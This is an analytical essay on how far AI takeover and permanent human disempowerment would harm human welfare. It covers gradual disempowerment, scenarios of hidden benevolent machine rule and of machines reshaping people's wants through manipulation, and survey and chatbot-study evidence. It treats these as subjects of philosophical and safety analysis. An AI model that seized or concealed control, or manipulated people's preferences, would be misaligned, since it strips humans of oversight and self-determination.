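# How bad a world of human subjugation by machines would be for human welfare

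## What subjugation by machines means, and how a loss of welfare is measured

Subjugation by machines is a possible future in which people survive but computers decide what happens to them. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), thought people might never regain control once computers had it. "If we're lucky," Minsky added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." He was talking about computers that run a country's economy or defences, and he compared switching one off to cutting off the country's food supply. Darrach noted that a computer could be dangerous without malice if it ranked its own efficiency above its ethical instructions.

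Pets can live well, though, and some people are cheerful about the comparison. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak expects machines to treat humans like cherished house pets, according to HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* In a 1966 passage that Scientific American quotes, Minsky wondered whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". So it is an open question how much worse off people would be under machine rule, and whether the loss shrinks or disappears if they are content or never find out. The answer depends on what people lose when they lose power, and on what makes a life go well.

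### Subjugation, disempowerment and domination

Subjugation is a lasting state in which machines can decide what happens to people and people cannot effectively resist or reverse it. Machines that leave everyone alone still subjugate people if they could interfere and nobody could stop them. A rogue system that engineers shut down after a week does not qualify, because its control does not last. Subjugation does not require the machines to be cruel or conscious.

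Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to shape their own lives or the future, whether or not anyone rules them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any machine gaining it. Disempowerment also comes in degrees. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a mild form, in which people who use today's chatbots come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Taking a chatbot's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment. At the other extreme, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it,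 though the paper allows that people in this condition might be alive and prosperous.

Domination is exposure to another's power to interfere at will, even if the other never uses that power. An employee whose boss could sack her on a whim is dominated, even if the boss is pleasant. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On his definition, which *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies to AI, one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests. Pettit uses "dominates" and "subjugates" interchangeably, but domination also occurs in milder forms between people who can quit, sue or move away, so here "subjugation" means domination without such an exit. Philosophers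 disagree about whether unused power is enough for domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018) treats this as one of the main disagreements in the field. Sparrow thinks a kind owner's pet is still unfree, but whether unused power makes anyone's life go worse is a further question.

### Why machines can gain power without people losing all of theirs

It is tempting to think of power as a fixed stock, so that whatever machines gain, people must lose. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that this runs two ideas together. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power *to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and for welfare the part that matters most is the capacity to build a flourishing life. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes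 rich and can do more than before. Her patients can do more too, because they are healthy, and nobody has less power as a result. Illegitimate power over others does not work like this, since somebody must always be on the receiving end. (Bales adds "illegitimate" because of cases like the honourable basketball coach, who orders the players about with their consent and for their good.)

The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns *power to*, the ability to achieve one's goals. Money and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Humans lose only if something further happens, for example if the machines take resources that people need or use their wealth to control people.

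Bales then distinguishes three ways people could lose out. Under domination, in his terms, machines hold illegitimate power over people. Under incapacitation, people can no longer secure food, shelter, friendship and the other things they need for a decent daily life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity loses its say over the direction of civilisation. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, machines might control people by paying for their labour, or by barring them from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do, and daily life might hardly suffer.

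In Bales's most striking case, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People have almost no say in what happens beyond Earth but can still live well. Whether machines have subjugated them depends on why the machines hold back from taking the Earth's resources too. Bales suggests that the machines might hold back because humans have weapons they could retaliate with, in which case people can still resist and are not subjugated. He also suggests that the machines might hold back out of some minimal concern for human flourishing. If that concern is all that protects people, they keep the Earth only because the machines allow it, and they are subjugated even if daily life feels exactly the same as in the first version.

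### Sudden seizure and slow loss

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how machines could take over slowly, without a plot or a sudden leap in capability, rather than in the abrupt takeover people usually imagine. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70% of output. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. If machines do the work, that reason weakens, much as it has in states that depend on oil revenue.

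This can happen without anyone intending it. Each firm or ministry that replaces its staff with machines is responding to ordinary competition, and the obvious remedies can backfire. For instance, if a government hands out the wealth that machines produce, its citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Subjugation could leave people comfortable or wretched. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a world where people remain wealthy, and may grow wealthier, while their share of influence shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this state to cattle on an industrial farm, whose food and housing depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

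A slow loss of influence counts as subjugation once the machines that run the economy and the state determine what happens to people and no vote, strike or revolt could change it. Some accounts of gradual loss include such a threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which is critical of these accounts, cites one that predicts a long decline in human autonomy, followed by a tipping point at which humans lose control of society.

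The definition covers subjugation by any route, but the route may affect welfare. People would notice a sudden seizure of control, and most would presumably dread it. A slow loss of control gives them decades to get used to their situation, and they may never learn of it. Contentment and ignorance are therefore fairly natural features of the slow route.

### Four reference cases

Four cases cover most of what matters for welfare. They differ in how the machines treat people, whether people know who is in charge, and where any contentment comes from.

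| Case | Treatment | Do people know? | Source of any contentment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh rule | Bad | Yes | There is little contentment |
| Kind rule that people know about | Good | Yes | Good conditions, which people judge by their own standards |
| Kind rule that is hidden from them | Good | No | Good conditions, together with a false belief that people are in charge |
| Kind rule that has reshaped what they want | Good | Yes, and they do not mind | Wants that the machines have altered |

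Most of these have earlier versions among the twelve futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises all twelve. In "Zookeeper", the nearest to harsh rule, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve. In "Protector God", the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

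None of the twelve quite matches the case where people's wants are reshaped. Bales comes closer in a footnote, where he draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes to say that people can exercise power by influencing what others want and believe until it suits them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest possible ways to do this, including manipulation that reliably overrides people's judgement and drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind.

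The cases are useful mainly when compared in pairs. Known and hidden kind rule differ only in what people know, so any difference in welfare between them comes from that knowledge. Comparing known kind rule with reshaped wants isolates the effect of contentment, and comparing known kind rule with harsh rule isolates the effect of treatment. Any actual future would be messier, with some people suspecting the truth and others faring worse than their neighbours.

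### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) says that what adds to someone's welfare is what is non-instrumentally good for them, meaning good in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Money, on this definition, is not part of welfare, though it can buy things that are. Philosophers mostly use three accounts of what is non-instrumentally good for a person. The differences between them show in the case of a retired carpenter who has grown muddled about money and whose daughter takes over his bank account. She pays every bill on time and he never runs short, but he can no longer spend anything without her agreement.

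Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse for the person living it. These experiences include emotions such as grief and the pleasure of reading an absorbing book. A hedonist would say the carpenter is better off if, over the years, the calm of not having to open the bills outweighs the humiliation of asking for his own money. On this view, his loss of control matters only to the extent that it affects how he feels.

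On the preference account, a person's life goes better as their wants are fulfilled and worse as they are frustrated. Believing that you have what you want is not enough. The carpenter wants to run his own affairs, and the new arrangement frustrates that want even on days when he doesn't think about it. But he also wants to keep his house and to stop worrying his daughter, and the arrangement serves both of those wants. Whether he is better off depends on whether he wants those two things more than he wants to run his own affairs. Since people sometimes want things that harm them, some defenders of this account count only the wants a well-informed person would have.

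On the objective account, some things, such as freedom, knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Pleasure can be on the list too. The carpenter's reduced independence is a loss to him even if he has come to prefer things as they are, though an end to debt might outweigh it. The list doesn't include the relative weight of each good, so two people who agree on every item can still disagree about how much independence a quiet life is worth.

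### The loss formula

Whichever account is right, the loss from machine rule has the same form. It is welfare at the baseline minus welfare under machine rule, summed over people and years:

**L = Σᵢ Σₜ (Bᵢₜ − Rᵢₜ)**

Here Bᵢₜ is the welfare of person *i* in year *t* at the baseline, which is the state we compare with the machine-ruled world. Rᵢₜ is that person's welfare in the same year under machine rule, and L is the total loss. The choice of baseline can change L a great deal. The values of B and R also depend on the account of welfare, but the subtraction is the same for every account.

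Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 10. Someone who would have lived at 7 instead lives at 5 under the machines for thirty years, and loses 60 points. Someone else, who would have been very poor and lived at 3, instead lives at 6 for the same thirty years and gains 90. L for the pair is −30, which is a net gain. The total doesn't show who bears the loss, so the separate figures are worth keeping. The formula also works only if welfare fits on a common scale and one person's gains can offset another's losses, which many philosophers dispute. Welfare can be compared person by person only for people who exist in both worlds. If machine rule changes who is born, one can compare only totals or averages.

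*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a similar formula for one person who relies on an AI adviser. Its index is what the person could have attained without the adviser, minus what they can expect to get if they keep responding to the adviser's messages. A benevolent adviser lowers the index, just as kind rule might lower L. The paper scores both terms by the wants the person had at the start, leaving aside the possibility that the relationship changes those wants. That possibility is the central problem in the case of reshaped wants, because people may have lost nearly everything by their old wants but nothing by their new ones.

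L measures only losses to people, and a world can lose value without any person being worse off. Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment might not push quality of life below today's level but would still be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Similarly, if machines filled Bales's galaxy with calculations that nobody, human or machine, had any reason to value, that could be a terrible waste even if everyone on Earth lived as well as they otherwise would have. People can also lose welfare while the total rises. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. If they are right, a machine-ruled world might contain more total welfare than a free human one and still be worse for every human in it.

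## If only experience counts: hedonism and the evidence on how loss of control feels

For a hedonist, machine rule can harm people only by making their lives feel worse, or by cutting short lives that feel good. To measure the harm, a hedonist takes each stretch of a person's life, asks how pleasant and how unpleasant it was, and multiplies by how long it lasted:

**H = Σₖ (pₖ − uₖ) × dₖ**

Here pₖ is the intensity of whatever is pleasant during stretch *k*, uₖ is the intensity of whatever is unpleasant, and dₖ is the length of the stretch. Three hours of worry at intensity 2 subtract 6 units, and a two-hour dinner with friends at intensity 4 adds 8, so an evening with both totals +2. The sum over a year's stretches is the person's welfare for that year, which a hedonist puts into the loss formula for B or R. Researchers can't measure these intensities directly, so they have to ask people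 how they feel, and some of their questions measure them much better than others.

The formula has no term for control, so a king and a pet with the same experiences have the same welfare.

### The hedonist's verdict on the four cases

Harsh rule is terrible on this measure. Machines that frighten or hurt people keep their suffering high, and people who cannot resist have no way to reduce it. Good medicine could make things worse by lengthening lives that consist mostly of suffering.

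Under hedonism, kind machine rule that people never discover is exactly as good for them as the conditions they live in. If machines secretly run the hospitals better than humans did, and life otherwise goes on as before, people are better off and the deception does them no harm. Many philosophers reject hedonism because of verdicts like this, usually citing Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

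Under hedonism, kind rule by machines that people know about differs from kind rule hidden from them only in how knowing makes people feel. Knowing could cause lasting dread, or it could make people feel better. They might also feel little about it, as most people do about the central bank.

A hedonist has no objection in principle to machines altering what people want, but would count the change as a benefit only if it made people's experience more pleasant. Someone who has lost all desire for independence may not mind being subjugated but still be bored every afternoon.

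For a hedonist, then, harsh rule is far worse than kind rule, but kind rule may be no worse than a free life, and might even be better, as long as the kindness lasts. Whether it is better is an empirical question that no argument about dignity can settle. The ideal study would track the moods of two groups of people, hour by hour and for decades, who had the same comforts and differed only in whether they knew that machines had permanent control over them. Nobody has run such a study. The available evidence comes from people who lack control in some other way, so the relevance of each result depends heavily on how closely their situation resembles machine rule.

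### How lost control gets into people's feelings

Fear is the most obvious way that losing control could make people feel worse. People who know that machines can do anything to them may worry about what the machines will do next, even if nothing bad has happened. Even mild worry can matter if it lasts. Unease at intensity 0.5 through sixteen waking hours takes away 8 units a day, as much as the dinner with friends adds. A long record of good treatment would presumably calm many people, though they would have no way to check the machines' intentions.

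People would also have to know they were subjugated to feel humiliated by it. The humiliation might come from having to ask permission, or from constant reminders that machines do everything better. But in ordinary life, humiliation comes partly from comparison with other people, and under machine rule other people would be in the same position. It is hard to say whether people would compare themselves with the machines instead.

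People can suffer from boredom and loss of purpose even if they don't know that machines rule them. If machines do all the useful work, a person may have nothing to get up for. To keep people feeling well, the machines would have to leave them things to do that seemed worth doing.

Machine rule could also make people feel better by improving their health, safety and leisure. Better medicine raises the hedonic total by reducing pain and lengthening lives. Fewer wars and crimes mean less terror and grief, and many people would be glad to give up their jobs. Some might also be relieved to have fewer decisions to make. Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, describe research on choice overload, in which people with too many options regret what they passed up and blame themselves for choosing badly. Obedient machines could provide most of these benefits without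 ruling anyone, which matters when comparing that world with one of subjugation but doesn't change how the ruled people would feel.

### Do most people have any control to lose?

One argument for expecting people to feel little loss is that most are already close to powerless. If a clerk in a large city quits, somebody much like her takes the job. Her shopping doesn't affect prices, and her vote almost certainly decides no election. A recession may cost her the job anyway, for reasons she doesn't understand and couldn't have influenced. Engineers she will never meet design her phone and the software that picks what she watches on it. Even her children will end up believing many things she doesn't. Yet people in her position are reasonably happy, because they care mostly about their families, friends and hobbies, and very few are troubled that they can't steer civilisation.

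If that is right, it is unclear why the clerk's days would get worse when machines replaced the engineers, bankers and officials, and they might get better. Europe's aristocrats lost most of their political power, but their descendants have antibiotics and central heating. Few of them would accept the risk of dying of smallpox to regain that power. A machine-run economy could offer everyone a similar exchange of power for better living conditions, and machine officials might give more weight to the clerk's welfare than human ones do.

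This argument has considerable merit, because influence over the course of history probably contributes very little to anyone's day-to-day mood. But the argument moves from the powerlessness of each person to the powerlessness of everyone, and these can have very different effects.

The clerk's vote makes no difference on its own, but a party that ignored millions of voters like her would lose office. An employer can replace her but cannot replace every clerk, so the going wage has to be good enough to attract somebody. She benefits from this even if she never votes and never asks for a raise. As Kulveit and colleagues argue, states and firms serve people largely because they need people's work. If they stopped needing anyone's work, the clerk would lose a protection she had never noticed, even though she had almost no personal influence to lose.

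She might not feel the difference if the machines go on treating her well, because a protection that nobody ends up needing has no effect on experience. The hedonist can therefore accept that part of the argument if kind rule lasts, but must still reject the prediction that life would carry on much as it does today, since the reasons for today's fairly decent treatment would be gone.

People could also lose the satisfaction of being needed, even under the kindest machine rule. A plumber who could easily be replaced by another still knows that his customers need a plumber. If machines fix every pipe, the whole trade loses the satisfaction of being useful. People who get their sense of purpose from raising children or playing in a band would lose less. Some satisfactions that people may lose are vicarious. Someone who has never read a scientific paper can still enjoy the thought that people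 worked out how old the universe is, and might be a bit deflated to learn that people will never again make a discovery like that. The feeling would be small, but a very large number of people could have it.

The argument also covers only one type of control. The clerk has no say over the economy, but she decides whom to marry, whether to move and what to do on Sunday. Machine rule might leave those choices to people or take them away. Most of the evidence on control and happiness concerns personal choices like these.

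### Freedom and mood across countries

The largest body of data comes from the Gallup World Poll, which typically interviews about 1,000 people per country each year. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, use it to examine what correlates with national happiness in 155 countries between 2005 and 2025. Respondents rate their life on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). They also say whether they experienced certain feelings for much of the previous day. Laughter, enjoyment and doing interesting things make up the positive score, and worry, sadness and anger make up the negative one. To measure freedom, respondents are asked whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives.

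Six factors together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores, and four of them are relevant to machine rule. The figures below are the estimated change in each score when one factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

| Factor | Ladder (0–10) | Positive emotions (0–1) | Negative emotions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people satisfied with their freedom (0–1) | +1.546 | +0.386 | −0.092 |
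| Share with someone to count on (0–1) | +2.820 | +0.309 | −0.337 |
| Income per person (natural logarithm) | +0.297 | no clear link | no clear link |
| Healthy life expectancy (per year) | +0.035 | no clear link | +0.003 |

The freedom figure of 1.546 is the estimated difference in average ladder score between a country where everyone is satisfied with their freedom and one where nobody is. Its standard error is 0.297, so the plausible range is about 1.0 to 2.1. Suppose, purely for illustration, that machine rule cut the satisfied share from 80% to 30%. The average ladder score would fall by about 0.8 points. The positive emotion score would fall by 0.19, which means the share of yes answers to the questions about laughter, enjoyment and interesting activities would drop by about 19 percentage points. The negative emotion score would rise by about 0.05.

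Could the machines make it up to people with money? On the ladder, the same equation implies that average income would have to rise between thirteen and fourteen times to cancel the drop. In the emotion columns no rise in income would do it, because richer countries do not report more positive emotion once the other factors are held fixed. Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder for ranking countries because it is more stable than reports about yesterday. A hedonist should prefer the emotion columns, since the ladder records a judgement about one's life and the emotions are much closer to p and u. This makes the result fairly awkward for anyone who expects material abundance to outweigh a felt loss of freedom. (Longer lives are an exception, because a hedonist counts extra good years whatever they do to the daily average.)

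When Helliwell and colleagues add emotions to the ladder equation, the coefficient on freedom drops from 1.546 to 0.734. They infer that much of the link between freedom and life evaluation runs through positive emotion, as a hedonist would hope.

These are associations, and Helliwell and colleagues recommend some caution. Happy people may feel freer, and other features of free countries may explain part of the link. The same people also answer the questions about freedom and happiness, so a cheerful temperament could inflate both answers. To check this, the team randomly split each country's respondents in half and used one half's answers on freedom to explain the other half's ladder scores. The estimates fell by less than 6%, so this last problem is minor.

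How far this estimate applies to machine rule depends on what the machines control. The question is about choosing what to do with one's own life, so the estimate is most relevant to kind rule that people know about and that tightly limits their daily choices. If the machines took over foreign policy but left people's jobs, marriages and free time alone, the satisfied share might hardly change. Under hidden rule, people would presumably still say they were satisfied. No country in the data has lost all its control to something non-human, so the estimate for a complete loss is an extrapolation.

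Fischer and Boer looked at misery more directly. They pooled studies of 420,599 people in 63 countries that used standard questionnaires on general distress, anxiety and burnout, and asked whether a country's wealth or its individualism better predicted the results. Individualism is a stand-in for autonomy here, because individualist cultures give people more freedom to decide the course of their lives and demand fewer sacrifices for the group. Individualism was the more consistent predictor. Wealth and individualism each predicted lower anxiety when considered separately, but only individualism did when both were in the same model. Fischer and Boer suggest that wealth may help mainly by making people more autonomous.

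The results for general distress were less clear. The effect of individualism was −0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1 with an average score of 0.17, and it was only marginally significant until wealth was controlled for. The relationship was also not linear. Among the most traditional and collectivist countries, slightly more individualism went with more distress, and among the most individualist countries the benefit levelled off.

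This evidence is less directly relevant to machine rule than the poll data, because it concerns how individualist a culture is rather than how much power its people have. One possible explanation for the bend at the collectivist end is that people suffer less from having few choices than from wanting more choices than they have. If so, the first generation under machine rule would feel the loss most, and people who grew up under it might feel little. But the data compare different countries at various stages of their history and do not follow anyone through such a change.

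### Life under authoritarian governments

Citizens of a dictatorship, like people ruled by machines, cannot vote their rulers out. If this kind of powerlessness made people's experience much worse, surveys should show it.

People without political freedom sometimes report no more distress than people who have it. Fischer and Boer's data include one sample from communist East Germany, of 304 people, whose average distress score was 0.11, compared with 0.15 for Germany, based on 5,519 people. One small sample proves little, and people in a police state may be careful about what they write on a form. Still, more recent figures also don't show that people need political freedom to become happier. Helliwell and colleagues list China and Viet Nam, both one-party states, among the countries whose average ladder score rose by at least a point between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025. Over the same period,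 fifteen western industrial countries became significantly less happy and only four became happier.

Afghanistan is the counterexample, with an average of 1.45 out of 10, the lowest in the ranking and more than six points below Finland's. Afghan women average 1.26. Afghans also report the fewest positive emotions of any country surveyed. War and poverty must account for much of this, along with Taliban rule, but Afghanistan is still the closest match in the data to the case of harsh rule.

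The effects of ending authoritarian rule are harder to determine. The five countries with the largest gains since 2006–2010 are Serbia, Bulgaria, Georgia, Latvia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, all of which had communist governments until around 1990. Those governments had been gone for more than fifteen years when the comparison began, so rising prosperity explains the gains at least as well as liberation does. Fischer and Boer cite an earlier study by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, which found that happiness rose in 45 of 52 countries and linked the rise to economic development, democracy and social tolerance. These three changes tend to occur together, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of democracy.

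This fits the order of cases a hedonist would expect. How rulers treat people makes a huge difference to how life feels, while whether people can remove them matters little enough that economic growth can mask the effect. The analogy is limited because human dictators need workers and soldiers, which gives the population some hold over them, and because they die. People in Hanoi or Beijing can reasonably expect some future government to be different. People under permanent machine rule could not, and hope may be a large part of how people get through the present.

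### Losing and regaining control of daily life

National surveys cannot show that control causes happiness, because they don't change how much control people have. The best-known experiment that tried to do this took place in a Connecticut nursing home. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, Langer and Rodin (1976) suspected that residents were in poor shape partly because they had almost nothing left to decide.

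Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and assigned each a treatment at random. On the fourth floor, the home's administrator gave a talk stressing that residents were responsible for themselves. Residents there could make choices, and each looked after a plant. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. They reported that the fourth-floor residents became more alert and active, with a better general sense of well-being.

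The effect on happiness was modest. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Langer & Rodin (1976)*, residents answered the question "How happy would you say you were in general?" on an eight-point scale. A companion entry, *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, shows that average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second between a week before the talk and three weeks after it. The difference between the two changes, about half a point, was statistically significant.

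The study is weaker than its fame suggests. It had 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, according to the database. It compared only two floors, so anything else that happened on one of them, such as the arrival of a cheerful nurse, could have produced the result. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports that the critic James Coyne sees the experiment as a product of the 1970s, when researchers ran striking studies with small samples and loose controls. A later claim that the residents with more responsibility also lived longer is weaker still. The psychologist Stuart McKelvie, writing to fellow teachers of psychology, noted that Rodin and Langer had published a correction to their calculation of the death rates, and accepted that the corrected result was probably not significant. He still thought the design and the other analyses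 respectable. In another of Langer's studies, hotel cleaners apparently became healthier after learning that their work counted as exercise, but The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* reports that an attempted replication in 2011 found no significant difference.

If the happiness result is roughly right, the fourth-floor residents felt better without gaining any power over the administrator, although the result is often cited as proof that people need control. She ran the building before and after the experiment, and she decided that the fourth floor would have choices and the second floor would not. This suggests that a kind machine ruler could prevent some of the felt loss by leaving people with small decisions and something to look after, such as a houseplant. But the happiness measurements covered only about a month, so they don't show whether the benefit would last for fifty years.

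People can also adapt to losing almost everything they could do. In locked-in syndrome, usually the result of a stroke, a person is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, and often communicates only by moving the eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Patients rated their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before the illness. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 rated themselves happy, with a median of +3, and 18 unhappy, with a median of −4. Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. Unhappiness was associated with anxiety and with dissatisfaction about getting out and about, recreation and the recovery of speech.

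Most healthy people would predict something far worse, which is a good reason to distrust any confident forecast of how machine rule would feel, including the forecast that it would be unbearable. But the 72% figure may overstate how many patients are happy. Fewer than half of the people contacted were included in the analysis, and the most miserable may not have replied. The link with time could mean that patients adapt, or that unhappy patients die sooner. Locked-in patients also depend on families and nurses who mostly love them or are at least accountable to someone, and they live in a world that other humans still run. They have lost the ability to do things, which is a different experience from being dominated by a stranger.

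Adaptation matters so much to a hedonist because the harm done by a bad feeling depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that knowingly living under kind machine rulers causes dread that takes 2 units of welfare from each person a year, while better health adds half a unit a year for sixty years. If the dread fades completely after ten years, each person loses 20 units to it and gains 30 from better health, ending up 10 units ahead. If equally intense dread never fades, each person loses 120 units and ends up 90 behind. A fairly small disagreement about how well people adapt can therefore reverse the hedonist's answer, and the studies of patients and nursing-home residents cannot settle how well people would adapt to a permanent loss of control to a ruler.

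### People who hand decisions to chatbots

In all of the evidence so far, people lost control to other humans or to illness. Studies of chatbot users are closer to the case here because they involve machines, but those machines don't rule anyone.

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models rated each conversation for the risk of distorting the user's beliefs or value judgements, or of leading them to act against their own values. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. Anthropic puts the rate of severe risk at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild risk was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations.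 Risk was highest on personal topics such as relationships, where about 8% of conversations carried at least a moderate risk.

These are mostly rates of *potential* disempowerment, meaning that the conversation could have had such an effect. Signs of an actual effect were even rarer, with distorted beliefs showing up in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

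A hedonist cares most about how losing control feels. *Who's in Charge?* also covers more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got more approval than average in all three categories. Users asked the chatbot of their own accord what to do, whether they were in the wrong, and exactly what to write to a girlfriend, and they usually accepted the answer. A few went much further, calling the chatbot "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. Some of them were role-playing, but these cases still suggest that not everybody finds subordination unpleasant.

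Approval of conversations fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement. Some had sent romantic messages written by the chatbot and immediately regretted it, saying "It wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly. This somewhat resembles the difference between known and hidden rule, in that people minded losing control only when they noticed it.

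But a thumbs up is a poor measure of hedonic welfare, because it covers only the conversation and not what happens afterwards. Some of the users who kept their false beliefs ended relationships, lost money or became isolated, and their conversations still scored well. People who rate conversations are also an unusual group, and there is no way to know how they would have rated a less flattering reply. The ratings show that people can enjoy giving up their judgement while they are doing it, but they can't show that people feel better over a year or a lifetime.

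In a smaller study, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. They kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work, and twelve spoke to the researchers again later. Participants most often reported feeling *more* in control of their lives. Rhonda, an American business owner, felt that she had gone from fulfilling about 60% of her potential to over 80%. She felt this even though her chatbot had once promised her a presentation for investors and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it.

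The people with the least stable lives felt the largest gains. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and was working several jobs, described her chatbot as a big sister and credited it with helping her leave her partner and reverse her prediabetes. Isaac, a young Singaporean who already felt in charge of his life, noticed no change. But Lila, who doubted herself before she used a chatbot, got stuck rewriting work emails because she assumed that anything it wrote would be better than her own work. Her case is a small example of the humiliation route, and it involved a tool she could switch off.

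The finding most relevant to machine rule is that participants felt more capable in their own lives but generally no more able to shape the labour market, the government or AI itself. Elsa, a German actor and writer, spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. Most participants were sceptical about the technology's social effects, and some mentioned extinction, but they did not plan to use it any less. This is roughly what we would expect if people's moods depend on their own affairs and not on the direction of civilisation. However, Google funded the study, which relied on 51 enthusiastic users' descriptions of their own feelings. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, and that short-term boosts could hide a slow loss of skill.

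Neither chatbot study involves anything permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence and temporary delegation are not enough for permanent disempowerment. Rhonda can cancel her subscription, and the users who regretted their messages could stop taking the chatbot's advice. Much of the pleasure of delegating may come from knowing that one can take the decision back. The participants who left big questions to others were still relying on people. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore who used chatbots for lesson plans and paperwork, was confident that his government would regulate AI for the good of society, which no human government could do under machine rule.

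## If getting what one wants counts: the preference account

Nathan, the Singaporean teacher who trusts his government to regulate AI, would feel just as confident if machines had secretly taken over that government. A hedonist would find no loss in this. On the preference account, Nathan has lost something if he wants human officials to be in charge. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on standard versions of the account, a person need not know that a want is fulfilled or feel any satisfaction.

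The preference account is attractive mainly because it ties a good life to what engages the person living it. A season ticket to the opera does not benefit a man who hates opera and always will, however good the singing. Under machine rule, how much power matters to the welfare of the ruled would depend on what they want, whatever philosophers or machines think it ought to be worth.

### Adding up wants

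The simplest way to measure welfare on this account is to weight each want by its strength:

**W = Σⱼ sⱼ × fⱼ**

Here sⱼ is the strength of want *j*, and fⱼ is +1 if the want is fulfilled and −1 if it is frustrated, with values in between for partial fulfilment. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, describes such a sum and points out that the unit does not matter as long as we can compare the strengths of different wants. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how long someone has had a want. If we count each want once for every year the person has it, we get a yearly figure that we can use as B or R in the loss formula.

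Suppose a bus driver called Ines wants a loving family (strength 10), good health (9), honest work (6) and a say in how society is run (4). The numbers are invented. Kind machines provide the first three and take away the fourth.

| Ines's situation | Family | Health | Honest work | A say | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and healthy | +10 | +9 | +6 | +4 | 29 |
| Free but chronically ill | +10 | −9 | +6 | +4 | 11 |
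| Machine rule | +10 | +9 | +6 | −4 | 21 |
| Machine rule with pointless work | +10 | +9 | −6 | −4 | 9 |

If Ines was healthy before, she loses 8 points a year under machine rule. That is twice the strength of her want for a say, because the want goes from fulfilled to frustrated. If she was ill and the machines cure her, she gains 10. In general, machine rule leaves her better off if the wants it newly fulfils are together stronger than the wants it newly frustrates. Kind machines can therefore do much more for someone who is sick or poor than for someone who already has most of what she wants.

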